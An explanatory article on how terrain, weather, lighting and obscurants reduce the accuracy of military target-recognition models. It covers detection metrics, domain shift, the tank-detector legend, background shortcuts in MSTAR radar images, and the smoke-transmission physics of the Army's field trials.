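# How terrain, season, weather and lighting affect military computer vision

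## How recognition models work and why a change of conditions lowers their accuracy

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and classifies military objects, such as tanks, trucks, ships and people, in data from cameras, thermal imagers and radars. Research on it goes back to the 1960s, and most current systems are neural networks trained on labelled images. Their accuracy depends on the terrain, region, season, weather and lighting in which the sensor captured the image. In conditions that the training images did not cover, a model usually misses more objects, raises more false alarms, or both. Press reports describe such drops in accuracy for Project Maven, the US military's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery, and civilian researchers have measured them on images of streets, wildlife and crops.

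*ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* (Dudgeon, 1998), a review from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, split automatic target recognition (ATR) into detection (whether the data contain a target) and classification (which type it is). Dudgeon also objected to treating ATR as a single problem. Software could already find a target of known appearance against an even background if there was enough contrast and the target covered about 50 to 100 pixels. It was harder to find partly hidden vehicles of variable appearance among buildings and other man-made objects.

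### Training and output

A detector is a model that marks objects in an image with a box, a class and a confidence score. To build one, people first draw boxes around the objects in a set of training images. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used photographs from fixed wildlife cameras. Biologists identified the species, and three to ten online workers per image drew boxes around the animals. The researchers then took a network already trained on a large public collection of everyday photographs and trained it further on 13,553 images from ten camera locations.

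During training, the network proposes boxes and classes for an image, a loss function measures how far these are from the human labels, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the loss. This repeats many thousands of times. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss, (1/n) Σ loss(f_θ(x_i), y_i), over the n training images x_i and their labels y_i. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for models under changed conditions, treats this procedure, called empirical risk minimization, as standard. The average includes only training images. If one in a hundred of them shows snow, snow scenes supply one hundredth of the terms in the average. If none does, the model's behaviour in snow depends entirely on what it learned from other images. The average also does not distinguish features of the object from background shortcuts, which are features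 of the scene that happen to predict the label.

In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) write the output of a detector M for an image x as M(x) = ⟨c, p⟩, where c is the object's class and p is its bounding box, given by a corner, a width and a height. In practice, a detector returns many such pairs, each with a confidence score, and the software discards those that score below a threshold the user sets.

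### Scoring a detector

Evaluators usually decide whether a predicted box counts as a hit by its intersection over union (IoU) with the human-drawn box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A common rule, which Beery and colleagues used, requires an IoU of at least 0.5. Under this rule, a shift of one pixel can turn a hit into a miss when an object is small in the image, as a distant vehicle is. If a predicted box of 10 by 10 pixels lies 3 pixels to the side of a human-drawn box of the same size, the boxes share 70 pixels and cover 130, so the IoU is 0.54 and the prediction is a hit. At 4 pixels the IoU falls to 0.43, and the prediction counts as both a missed object and a false alarm.

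The detection rate is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Radar engineers call it the probability of detection, and machine-learning researchers call it recall. *CT-CFAR A Robust CFAR Detector Based on CLEAN and Truncated Statistics* (2025) uses both names for the same fraction, correct detections divided by all objects present.

False alarms are harder to express as a fraction because, as Dudgeon explains, nobody can say how many separate opportunities for error a stretch of imagery contains. Evaluators therefore often report false-alarm density, the number of wrong detections per square kilometre searched. How to interpret this figure depends heavily on the size of the area. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (2024) computes the density for unexploded ordnance on a runway segment of 4,270 square metres, where one wrong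 detection amounts to about 234 per square kilometre. *Wavelength-Resolution SAR Ground Scene Prediction Based on Image Stack* (2022) reports a radar method that found 98% of known targets at roughly 0.3 false alarms per square kilometre. Over a search area of 1,000 square kilometres, even that excellent result would give an analyst some 300 false alarms to check.

Lowering the confidence threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm density, so neither figure is very informative alone. Mean average precision (mAP) summarizes the trade-off in one number. As the threshold falls, recall (the detection rate) rises, while precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, tends to fall. The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision for one class, and mAP is the mean across classes. Some benchmarks also average over stricter rules for how closely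 a box must overlap the true one, which lowers the score considerably.

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) traces a move in radar research from detection and false-alarm probabilities towards accuracy and average precision. Mean average precision (mAP) does not show how a detector performs at a particular threshold. Beery and colleagues' detectors scored above 70% mAP, but at the threshold where they found 95% of the animals, their precision was 1%, or 99 wrong boxes for each right one. A ten-point fall in mAP also does not mean a ten-point fall in detection rate, and there is no general conversion between the two. False alarms per frame, which *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) lists among current infrared metrics, cannot be converted to false alarms per unit area without knowing how much ground a frame covers.

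### Sensors

Visible cameras record reflected light, so they need the sun or lamps. Image intensifiers, which most night-vision goggles use, amplify faint moonlight and starlight. Thermal cameras record the heat radiation that objects emit, so they can work in complete darkness. They detect either mid-wave infrared (wavelengths of about 3 to 5 micrometres) or long-wave infrared (about 8 to 12). Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image in which each pixel encodes the energy and timing of the echoes (*Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, 2026). SAR works by day and night, and weather affects it less than it affects cameras (*Discriminative models for robust image classification*, 2016). SAR images have a particular weakness, speckle, which is a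 grain of bright and dark spots that, according to Dudgeon, changes markedly when the viewing angle shifts by a few degrees.

### Domain shift

A domain shift is a difference between the images that a model learned from and those that it later meets. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, define it formally: with X for the inputs and Y for the labels, the joint distributions in the source S and the target T differ, P_S(X,Y) ≠ P_T(X,Y). Here S is the training condition and T the deployment condition. ("Target" in this sense has nothing to do with military targets.)

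A change of conditions can alter a military image through the object, the background, or the path between object and sensor. Mud or snow on the hull, a camouflage net, open hatches, or a warm rather than cold engine can change the object's appearance. The background may change from sand to forest or from fields to a town, and with it the clutter, meaning the objects and textures that resemble targets to a sensor or a model. Dudgeon considered the range of possible backgrounds even larger than that of target appearances, and harder to model. Fog, rain, smoke or dust can weaken and scatter the radiation on its way to the sensor. Snowfall changes all three at once by covering the vehicle, whitening the ground and filling the air with flakes. A study that compares clear summer images with images of a snowstorm therefore measures the combined effect of these changes.

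In classical detection theory, a change of conditions can lower accuracy either by making the learned threshold unsuitable or by making targets harder to distinguish from the background. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector reduces each patch of an image to one number, which averages 0 for bare ground and 3 for vehicles, with a normal spread (standard deviation) of 1 around each average. Training sets the threshold at 1.5, so the detector finds 93% of the vehicles and wrongly flags 7% of the ground patches. If dusk lowers every value by 1.5, the old threshold finds only 50% of the vehicles. The vehicles still differ from the ground as much as before, so moving the threshold to 0 restores the 93%. If thick fog instead lowers the vehicle average to 1 and leaves the ground average at 0, a threshold of 0.5 finds 69% of the vehicles and flags 31% of the ground, and any other threshold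 improves one of these figures only by worsening the other. A neural network uses thousands of such numbers and sets its boundaries in many dimensions, but both kinds of failure still occur.

### Signal loss and mismatch gap

A measured drop usually mixes the two. To separate them, let A(S,T) be the accuracy of a model trained in condition S and tested in condition T. Then

A(S,S) − A(S,T) = [A(S,S) − A(T,T)] + [A(T,T) − A(S,T)]

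The left side is the drop in accuracy that users see when they move a model from its training condition to a new one. The first bracket is the signal loss, which remains even for a model trained in the deployment condition, because the image carries less information. The second bracket is the mismatch gap, which training in the deployment condition would remove.

In a hypothetical example, a model finds 80% of vehicles in the conditions it was trained on and 30% in a new condition, where a model trained in that condition finds 65%. Of the 50-point drop, 15 points (80 to 65) are signal loss and 35 (65 to 30) are mismatch.

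The split helps decide what to buy. More images from the new condition, or a training method that adapts to it, can recover the 35 points. Recovering the other 15 requires a different sensor, a shorter range or better weather. Dudgeon similarly argued that research money should go to algorithms where the best one falls well short of what the sensor data allow, and to sensors where it comes close to that limit but is still not good enough. A(T,T) describes a particular kind of model, and a better one might extract more from the same foggy image, so a measured signal loss is only an estimate of the information lost to the weather.

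Calderon and colleagues published the same equation for language models. Across more than 14,000 shifts between kinds of text, they found that a large drop in performance often occurred because the new text was harder, not because the model had failed to transfer what it learned. *WILDS* makes the same point about photographs of wheat fields. Wheat heads are harder to tell apart where the plants grow more densely, so a detector would score lower in those fields even if it had been trained on them.

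In *BDD100K*, a large set of American driving videos, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) provide the data for every term for a real detector. They trained the same detector on 30,000 images from each condition and tested it in both. The table gives their average precision and, in the last three columns, values calculated from it.

| Training → deployment | A(S,S) | A(S,T) | A(T,T) | Drop | Signal loss | Mismatch gap |
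|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day → not day | 30.6 | 23.6 | 25.3 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| Not day → day | 25.3 | 25.9 | 30.6 | −0.6 | −5.3 | 4.7 |
| City → not city | 29.5 | 26.5 | 24.3 | 3.0 | 5.2 | −2.2 |

Yu and colleagues treated the seven-point difference between day and night as a gap for further work to close, but their figures show that training on night images would have recovered less than two of those points. A model trained on night images scores no lower by day than at night, but its daytime score is 4.7 points below that of a model trained on daytime images. An evaluator who looked only at the drop between conditions would have called the night-trained model robust. In the last row, the mismatch gap is negative because the model trained on city images beat the locally trained one outside the city. One likely reason is that city streets hold more cars and people per image, so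 30,000 city images contain more labelled examples.

These numbers support only tentative conclusions, because the day and night test sets show different streets with different traffic, the detector dates from 2018, and each entry is a single value without an error margin. When *WILDS* repeatedly trained a detector of the same family on the wheat images, the scores had a standard deviation of nearly two points, as much as the whole mismatch gap in the first row. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) uses a split of the same videos that could support a newer calculation, with 19,395 training images from clear days and 18,310 from clear nights.

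### Why the third number is usually missing

The decomposition works only if the models have had equal amounts of training data and the test sets match in targets, range and sensor. If the local model in the invented example had been trained on only a few hundred images and therefore scored 50% instead of 65%, the calculation would give 30 points of signal loss and 20 of mismatch. A loss caused by too few labeled images would then be attributed to the weather. If the vehicles in the winter test were twice as far away as those in the summer test, the effect of distance would also be counted as signal loss.

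Few studies can meet these demands, mainly because A(T,T) requires a large labelled training set from the condition for which labelled images are scarce. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes the common situation of having enough labels from a new place to evaluate a model there, but too few to train one. Public datasets often have the same limitation. RTTS, a dataset surveyed in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors* (2021), has labels only for its test images. Labelled military images are even scarcer. *A Comparison of Target Detection Algorithms Using DSIAC ATR Algorithm Development Data* notes that labelled infrared images are very limited and that models trained on colour photographs do not transfer readily to infrared. The dataset in its title is a US Army collection of visible and mid-wave infrared images, which DSIAC, a US Defense Department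 information centre, supplies with weather records.

A typical published result compares a model's accuracy under familiar conditions with its accuracy under new ones. Beery and colleagues found that detection mAP fell from about 77% at familiar camera locations to about 71% at new ones, and that the error rate in naming the species from the full image rose from 19% to 41%. To make the comparison fair, they kept to one region and checked that the mix of species was similar. But they had no model trained at the new locations, so we can't tell how much of either change came from harder scenes.

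None of the datasets in *WILDS* has enough labelled data for a full A(T,T). As a partial substitute, for several of them the benchmark compares the transferred model with one trained on a mixture of both conditions. The mixed model scored 13.7 points higher on wheat heads (63.3 against 49.6) and 16.3 points higher on classifying satellite images in the worst-scoring region (48.6 against 32.3). Both models were tested on the same images, so the difficulty of the images cannot explain these gaps. The gaps are close to a mismatch gap but may understate it, because the mixed model has to handle both conditions.

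Domain adaptation trains a model using images from the deployment condition, usually unlabelled. Papers on it often also report an "oracle" score from a model trained with full labels for that condition. *A Survey on Deep Domain Adaptation and Tiny Object Detection* (2021) lists a score of 36.5 for an adapted model on cars in fog and 43.5 for the oracle. The seven-point gap is the mismatch that adaptation did not remove. The fog is synthetic, added by software to clear street photographs.

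## The tank-detector story of the 1960s and documented cases of models reading the background

The best-known example of a model relying on the background is a story about a tank detector. In the version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published in 2008, the US Army wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks among trees. The researchers took 100 photographs of trees with tanks and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set, and found that it sorted the other half without error. When the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

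Lecturers and journalists have repeated the story for more than thirty years, but nobody has produced a report of the experiment. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the independent writer Gwern collected dozens of retellings and concluded that the failure probably never happened.

### Where the story comes from

The earliest printed version in Gwern's collection is in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart. In their version, the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud, the reverse of Yudkowsky's. They introduced the story as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the study of neural networks). Jeff Kaufman, in the blog post *Detecting Tanks* (2015), noticed that Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story in a 1992 book in nearly the same words, but without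 "the legend of". Neither text cites a source. Kaufman also ruled out one candidate for the original experiment, an Army data collection at Fort Carson, because it dates from November 1993, after both texts.

In a 2011 video, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told a version of the story that does not involve weather. In his version, a perceptron, an early kind of neural network, perfectly separated forest scenes with camouflaged tanks from those without. A few hours later, the researchers found that someone had developed the two rolls of film differently, making one set of pictures slightly darker. Minsky gave no names or date, and placed the event only at "one of our research institutions". He was far more specific about a similar mistake that he said he had found himself. A friend's perceptron seemed to tell Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students, but the notes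 in a bottom corner of each page were enough to separate the two sets.

Other versions set the experiment in the 1980s or the Gulf War, or replace the empty forest with Soviet tanks or plywood dummies. In some, the network learns the angle of the shadows because the photographer took the tank pictures in the morning and the others after lunch. Gwern considers this disagreement on almost every detail a mark of an urban legend.

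The most plausible account of the story's origin is in a 2013 email to Yudkowsky from Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who ran an image-processing company in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. Fredkin wrote that about half a century earlier he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture of a field. After the talk, he said that the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day, and suggested that the net had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He did not claim that anyone had tested this.

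### Kanal and Randall's tank recogniser

A real project of the period did use such a network to find tanks. Laveen Kanal described it in a short 1991 memoir, which Gwern quotes. In 1962 and 1963, at the electronics company Philco-Ford, Kanal's group built a classifier from threshold logic units, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The units in the first layer covered small, overlapping patches of the image and fed two further layers, which made the decision. The group estimated the weights with statistical methods instead of repeated rounds of training.

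Kanal and N. C. Randall published the design in 1964 as *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*. According to Kanal, the system recognised tanks in aerial photographs well enough that the Army agency funding the project classified the final reports. The money the agency had promised for the next stage then went to a group working on optical filtering.

Kanal and Randall reduced the photographs to two-valued images with a step that they called a Laplacian. A Laplacian replaces the brightness I of each pixel with a measure of how much it differs from its neighbours. In its common form:

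L(x,y) = I(x+1,y) + I(x−1,y) + I(x,y+1) + I(x,y−1) − 4·I(x,y)

For a pixel of brightness 120 with four neighbours of 100, subtracting four times the pixel's brightness from the sum of its neighbours gives 400 − 480 = −80. If a brighter day adds 50 to every pixel, the result is still 600 − 680 = −80. Kanal's group noted in a 1962 report that the operation "eliminates absolute brightness scale". A classifier that receives only such images has little chance of learning to tell bright photographs from dim ones, which is what Fredkin suspected had happened.

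The filter preserves sharp edges, including those of shadows cast in sunshine, so it would not by itself rule out the Dreyfus version, in which the network learned to tell woods with shadows from woods without them. Gwern argues against that version by pointing out that the photographs appear to have been taken from a low altitude in similar, possibly controlled, lighting.

Gwern also cites missing evidence to argue that the story is a legend. Neither the 1964 paper nor Kanal's memoir mentions a failure or a later test that could have revealed one. Fredkin, who was well placed to hear if the story had been confirmed, never reported that it was. If the Army had run some other neural network project on tanks, Gwern would expect declassified reports or offshoots to have surfaced by now.

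Gwern's argument against the popular version is persuasive, since the details contradict each other and nobody has a first-hand account. The reconstruction of how the story began is less certain. Gwern is guessing that Fredkin heard Kanal or Randall speak, and a failure would have appeared in the final reports, which are classified.

### Whether the story exaggerates the problem

Gwern also argues that dataset bias is real but that the tank story exaggerates it. He says several features of modern training make it hard for a model to rely on a shortcut as crude as average brightness. Engineers usually standardise pixel values, which removes overall differences in brightness, and they randomly shift, crop, brighten and darken the training images. Convolutional networks, the usual type for images, favour edges and shapes. Engineers first train most of these networks on a million or more photographs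 in a thousand categories, where no single shortcut works for long. Researchers can also draw heatmaps showing which parts of an image most influence the output, and they would notice if the tank were not among them.

He cites Torralba and Efros, who in 2011 trained classifiers on one public photograph collection and tested them on others. A car classifier's accuracy fell from 57% on its own collection to 36% on another, a large drop that still left it far from useless. He writes that if biased training data regularly ruined deployed systems, people would have plenty of true examples and would not need a fictional one from the 1960s.

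He does list some true cases. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had students photograph 54 classes of insects preserved in alcohol, working through one box, and therefore one class, at a time. The alcohol formed bubbles whose patterns differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a heatmap showed that it relied on the bubbles and not the insects. In a competition to classify fish, one contestant's network appeared to solve the problem almost at once but failed on the organisers' validation images, because it had been predicting the fish from the boat in the picture.

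In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues made a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They wrote that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally" to find out whether people could spot the fault with the help of an explanation tool called LIME, and almost all of them could. Many writers mention the network, and some present it as an accident. It does not belong on the list, because it shows that a network can learn snow in place of an animal if someone selects the images to that end, but not how often this happens unintentionally.

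### Wildlife cameras at new locations

Beery and colleagues provide better evidence, because they built their test around ordinary data. They randomly chose 20 camera locations in the American Southwest, with 57,868 images in 15 animal classes. At ten locations, they trained on photographs from even-numbered days and tested on photographs from odd-numbered days, so that season and vegetation were similar in both sets. They used nine other locations only for testing and the last one for tuning.

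In these data, a network could make a fair guess at the animal by recognising the place. Each fixed camera photographed the same rocks and bushes thousands of times, and each location had its own mix of species. On whole images, as described earlier, the error rate rose from 19% to 41% at new locations.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with the image cropped to the box around the animal, which removes most of the background. Errors fell to 8.1% at familiar locations and 19.6% at new ones. Cropping roughly halved the gap, from 22 percentage points to 11.5, which is consistent with the background contributing to it. But the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. The cropped images also differed between locations in lighting, viewing angle, type of camera flash and the margin of ground around the animal.

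More images from the same places hardly helped. The network correctly named 80.6% of animals in cropped images from new locations when it was trained on a quarter of the images per location, and 83.4% when it was trained on all of them. Beery and colleagues estimated that a class needed about 10,000 training examples to reach the same error rate at new locations as it did with 500 at familiar ones. This estimate is rough because the fitted lines behind it explain only about a quarter of the variation between classes.

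These results partly support Gwern. The networks were trained with the safeguards he lists (pretraining on a large photograph collection, and random cropping, flipping and colour changes), and they still identified most of the animals correctly at new locations. But they made more than twice as many mistakes there as at the old locations, and a test on new days at the old locations would not have revealed this increase.

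### Radar images of vehicles and the ground around them

The most closely studied military case is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of synthetic aperture radar images of ground vehicles. Sandia National Laboratories collected the images in the 1990s for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The standard test has ten vehicle types, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, several armoured personnel carriers, a ZIL truck and a D7 bulldozer. Every image shows one vehicle in the centre with open ground around it, so the test measures only classification, not the number of false alarms per unit area. Researchers train a network on images from a radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal and test it on images taken at 15 degrees, and many networks exceed 99% accuracy.

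The two-degree change in radar angle between the training and test sets barely alters the background. If the radar images a T-72 from all sides on one patch of grass and a BTR-70 personnel carrier on another, then repeats both runs from a slightly lower angle, every T-72 image in both sets contains the first patch and every BTR-70 image contains the second. A network can then pass the test by learning the patches. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) attributes the problem to this kind of non-random collection. The scenes are all flat grassland, but the height, density and water content of the vegetation, which affect how the ground scatters radar, differed from one vehicle type to another.

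Li and colleagues demonstrated the link from the images themselves by calculating each vehicle type's signal-to-clutter ratio in decibels, 20·log₁₀(mean brightness of the vehicle ÷ mean brightness of the clutter). The ratio varied between types, and the pattern was very similar in the training and test images. A network could therefore improve its score by measuring how bright the grass was relative to the vehicle, which is close to what Fredkin suspected in the 1960s.

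### Masking parts of the image

Researchers can test whether a network uses the background by hiding it. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on whole MSTAR images. They then used an existing outline of each vehicle to divide the test images into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding clutter. They blacked out one or two of these areas, ran the network again and counted the correct answers. The table gives the results for six of the ten vehicles.

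| Vehicle | Whole image | Vehicle hidden | Clutter hidden | Only vehicle visible | Only clutter visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 tank | 97% | 0% | 17% | 16% | 0% |
| BTR-70 carrier | 100% | 29% | 5% | 6% | 70% |
| BRDM-2 armoured vehicle | 99% | 88% | 9% | 3% | 37% |
| ZIL truck | 97% | 97% | 34% | 36% | 97% |
| D7 bulldozer | 100% | 0% | 87% | 88% | 0% |
| ZSU air-defence vehicle | 99% | 4% | 99% | 99% | 4% |
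| All ten types | 98% | 27% | 33% | 34% | 23% |

On average, hiding the ground did almost as much harm as hiding the vehicle. The network correctly named the BTR-70 in 70% of images that showed neither the vehicle nor its shadow. Belloni and colleagues attribute this to the training and test images sharing the same ground.

The rows for single vehicles need caution. A network that labelled every uncertain image "ZIL" would score close to 100% on ZIL trucks with the truck hidden, even if it had learned nothing about the ground beneath them. Belloni and colleagues raise this possibility. The same may apply to the bulldozer and the air-defence vehicle when the clutter is black. A table showing the wrong labels as well as the right ones would settle whether this happened.

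Blacking out an area also produces an image unlike the complete ones the network was trained on, so part of each drop would occur even if the hidden area held nothing useful. The problem is worse in radar images because real shadows are dark too. Belloni and colleagues suggest filling the hidden area with values that resemble clutter.

Another remedy is to train and test a new network on masked images. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), which summarises earlier work on MSTAR, mentions a network trained on background clutter alone that reached over 40% accuracy, where guessing would give about 10%. The ground alone therefore carries information about the label. The same review reports that Heiligers and Huizing achieved 97.2% on images of the vehicle alone, far above the 34% in the table, most likely because their network was also trained on masked images. If so,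 the vehicle provides nearly all the information the task requires, and networks learn the ground because it is in the training images and using it lowers the training loss.

Radar pulses can bounce between the vehicle and the ground before they return, and these echoes land outside the vehicle's outline, in the area masked as clutter. Because they contain information about the vehicle's height and shape, neither form of masking proves that everything outside the outline is a shortcut.

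### Dividing the credit between vehicle and ground

The effect of masking an area depends on which others are already hidden. Revealing the clutter adds 13 points if nothing else is visible (assuming 10% for a blank image) and 65 points if everything else is. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players, averages each area's contribution over every order in which the areas could be revealed. In Belloni and colleagues' figures, the clutter comes first in two of the six possible orders (+13 each), follows only the vehicle in one (34% to 65%, +31), follows only the shadow in one (16% to 27%, +11) and comes last in two (+65 each). Its average contribution is 33 of the total 88 points, or 38%. The same calculation gives 47% for the vehicle and 15% for the shadow.

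Li and colleagues applied the method to eight networks, but used each network's score for the correct class instead of its accuracy, and noise instead of black. The clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, also had the highest clutter share, 50%, and the vehicle accounted for only 27% of its decisions. High accuracy on the standard test therefore doesn't show that a network has learned to recognize the vehicles.

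They also tested the brightness explanation directly by rescaling the clutter in each training image so that the signal-to-clutter ratio took a random value between, for example, 11 and 14 decibels. To bring an image from 15 decibels to 12, they would multiply the clutter by 10^(3/20), which makes it about 1.4 times as bright. The clutter's share fell, which confirms that networks had been using the ratio. It remained substantial in the larger networks because they had also learned the texture of the grass, which rescaling doesn't change.

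These results weaken two of Gwern's arguments. The network with the 50% clutter share was first trained on ordinary photographs, as was Belloni and colleagues' network, which was also trained on randomly shifted images. Both precautions helped but did not make the networks ignore the grass. Without the random shifts, Belloni and colleagues' network appeared to depend more on the background for several vehicles, and without the photographs, Li and colleagues' most accurate network would have reached only 55% accuracy. Gwern also notes that ordinary held-out test images revealed the problem in most of his real cases, but MSTAR's held-out images do not reveal it because they show the same ground as the training images. His demand for examples of deployed systems remains unmet, because all these results concern a benchmark.

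*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) came to the opposite conclusion about MSTAR, using heatmaps to argue that a network classified the vehicles from the target alone. Heiligers and Huizing had used one of the same heatmap methods, Grad-CAM, on a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on background clutter for six of the ten classes. The two studies examined different networks, so both findings may be correct. But a heatmap only marks areas that influence the output, and doesn't show what would happen if the ground changed.

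*Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes a classifier that began to use the background once it was linked strongly enough to the vehicle type. The classifier, a tree tensor network, first scored 99.05% on MSTAR while mostly neglecting the background. The researchers then added noise to the background in a pattern that depended on the vehicle type, and retrained the classifier. It scored 99.86% on test images with the same noise but 82.18% on the original images, about 17 points below its first score.

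Researchers have designed networks specifically to ignore clutter, but published assessments of how well they do so differ. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) divided images into vehicle and clutter for a test in which the scene changes. It reported a clutter share of 56% for an older network, MVGGNet, and described the effect of the background on its own method as minimal. *IRASNet* (2024) examined that method with a related measure and found that it still used clutter for its decisions, though much less than its predecessors. It claimed minimal reliance for its own network. Percentages from different papers are also hard to compare. Li and colleagues, who treated the shadow as a separate area, gave MVGGNet a clutter share of 34%.

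### Swapping backgrounds and moving to a new site

In a background swap, the researcher cuts each vehicle out of its test image, places it on ground from images of another vehicle type and runs the trained network without further training. The network's answers stay the same if it uses only the vehicle, but if it uses only the ground, it classifies each vehicle as the type that the ground came from. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* cites a swap on MSTAR in which accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%, so the network relied on both.

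Swapping the background avoids the black areas left by a mask and directly tests whether the network relies more on the vehicle or the ground. The image is still artificial, though. The cut leaves a seam that the network may react to, and echoes between the vehicle and its original ground are either lost or end up on ground that could not have produced them. The drop in accuracy also depends on how different the new ground is, so exchanging one patch of grass for another from the same range cannot show how a network would perform over snow, sand or rubble.

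Only a test at a new site can show that. The researcher trains the model at some places and tests it at others, as Beery and colleagues did. Later studies of satellite detectors do the same with whole regions. This test is the closest to real use and requires no image editing, but it changes many conditions at once, so a lower score does not identify the cause. To separate the causes, the researcher has to combine the test with masking or cropping, or train a second model at the new site.

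The standard MSTAR test contains no such move. Belloni and colleagues come somewhat closer with a second dataset of laboratory radar images of model tanks about 1.5 metres long. They recorded the images in three periods, each with a different background, and used all the images from a given period for either training or testing. The better of their two training methods scored 98% on MSTAR and 92% on the laboratory images, and the simpler one scored 96% and 79%. The backgrounds can explain only part of these drops, because the turret positions and the radar's viewing angle also changed between training and testing, and plastic models reflect radar less clearly than steel vehicles do.

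## Smoke, dust, fog, rain and air turbulence from the field trials of the 1970s to today

In the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli forces used smoke to hide their tanks from antitank missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smoke Defense Ready but Not Needed in Gulf*. The US Army was by then buying electro-optical systems, which include thermal sights, image intensifiers and laser rangefinders. It expected to use them in combat in central Europe, where fog, low cloud and rain are common, so it needed to know how much radiation would still reach a sensor through these obscurants, suspended materials that weaken and scatter light or heat radiation.

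### The smoke trials

The Army measured smoke first. Edgewood Arsenal's *A Catalog of Optical Extinction Data for Various Aerosols/Smokes* reports how strongly smoke made from fog oil, a petroleum oil, blocked visible light, near-infrared light and both thermal bands in tests in December 1975. In 1976 the Army made Dugway Proving Ground, in the Utah desert, one of its smoke test sites.

It also ran a series of field trials called Smoke Week, in which researchers viewed targets through smoke with working sensors. *Obscuration effects of smoke clouds* (Clement, Kleindienst and Dimmeler, 1995) describes tests at the fifteenth Smoke Week, held in Florida in May 1993. The researchers aimed two thermal imagers, one working at 2 to 5 micrometres and the other at 8 to 11, at military targets and point sources about 600 metres away. They also tested two laser rangefinders, at 1.54 and 10.59 micrometres.

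The basic instrument for such work is the transmissometer, which sends a beam of known strength through the cloud and measures the fraction that gets through. An instrument that the Army was replacing in 2014 had been in use for 20 to 30 years, according to Defense One's *ARL finds new ways to measure the fog of war* (2014).

Argonne National Laboratory's *Survey and evaluation of field data suitable for smoke hazard model evaluation*, written in 1984 and 1985, found that Smoke Weeks III and IV had produced the best measurements of how fog-oil smoke spreads. Even so, it rated the available data as only marginally suitable for testing models of the smoke's effects on health and the environment, partly because of doubts about the sampling methods and the weather records.

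The Army's Atmospheric Sciences Laboratory collected its models of these effects in a set of computer programs called the Electro-Optical Systems Atmospheric Effects Library (EOSAEL). An early description, *Effects Of Atmospheric And Man-Made Obscurants On Visual Contrast* (Shirkey, 1981), lists clouds, fog, haze, rain, atmospheric gases, vehicle dust, and smoke and dust from artillery. *Determination Of Atmospheric Effects Through Eosael* (Shirkey, 1988) explains that the programs were designed to give reasonably accurate answers in little computing time rather than to calculate from first principles. Their main output was transmission, the fraction of the radiation that reaches the sensor, which matters for neural networks as much as for gunners.

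### Transmission, contrast and visibility

The Department of Defense's *Quantitative Description of Obscuration Factors for Electro-Optical and Millimeter Wave Systems* (1986), a handbook for engineers, gives the transmission through a cloud of smoke or dust as

T = exp(−αCL)

Here C is the obscurant's concentration in grams per cubic metre, and L is the path length through the cloud in metres. The mass extinction coefficient α, in square metres per gram, is the area of the beam that one gram of the material blocks at a given wavelength. With α = 6, a concentration of 0.01 grams per cubic metre and a path of 50 metres, the exponent is −3 and 5% of the light gets through. Doubling either the concentration or the path length reduces this to 0.25%.

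Humidity can greatly increase the mass of smoke. According to the Department of Defense, one gram of smoke from hexachloroethane, a common filling for smoke pots, becomes 1.5 grams of droplets at 10% relative humidity and 5.5 grams at 90%, because the particles absorb water from the air. If a smoke pot let half the light through at 10% humidity, it would let through about 8% of the light at 90% humidity, assuming the extinction coefficient α stays the same. Fog oil does not absorb water this way.

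Haze and fog usually fill the whole path to the target, so engineers combine α and C into one extinction coefficient, b, measured per kilometre. The transmission over a range of R kilometres is then exp(−bR). The particles also scatter daylight into the camera, which makes dark objects look brighter and paler. Contrast is the difference in brightness between an object and its background, divided by the brightness of the background. For an object against the sky at the horizon, it falls with range as

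K(R) = K₀ · exp(−bR)

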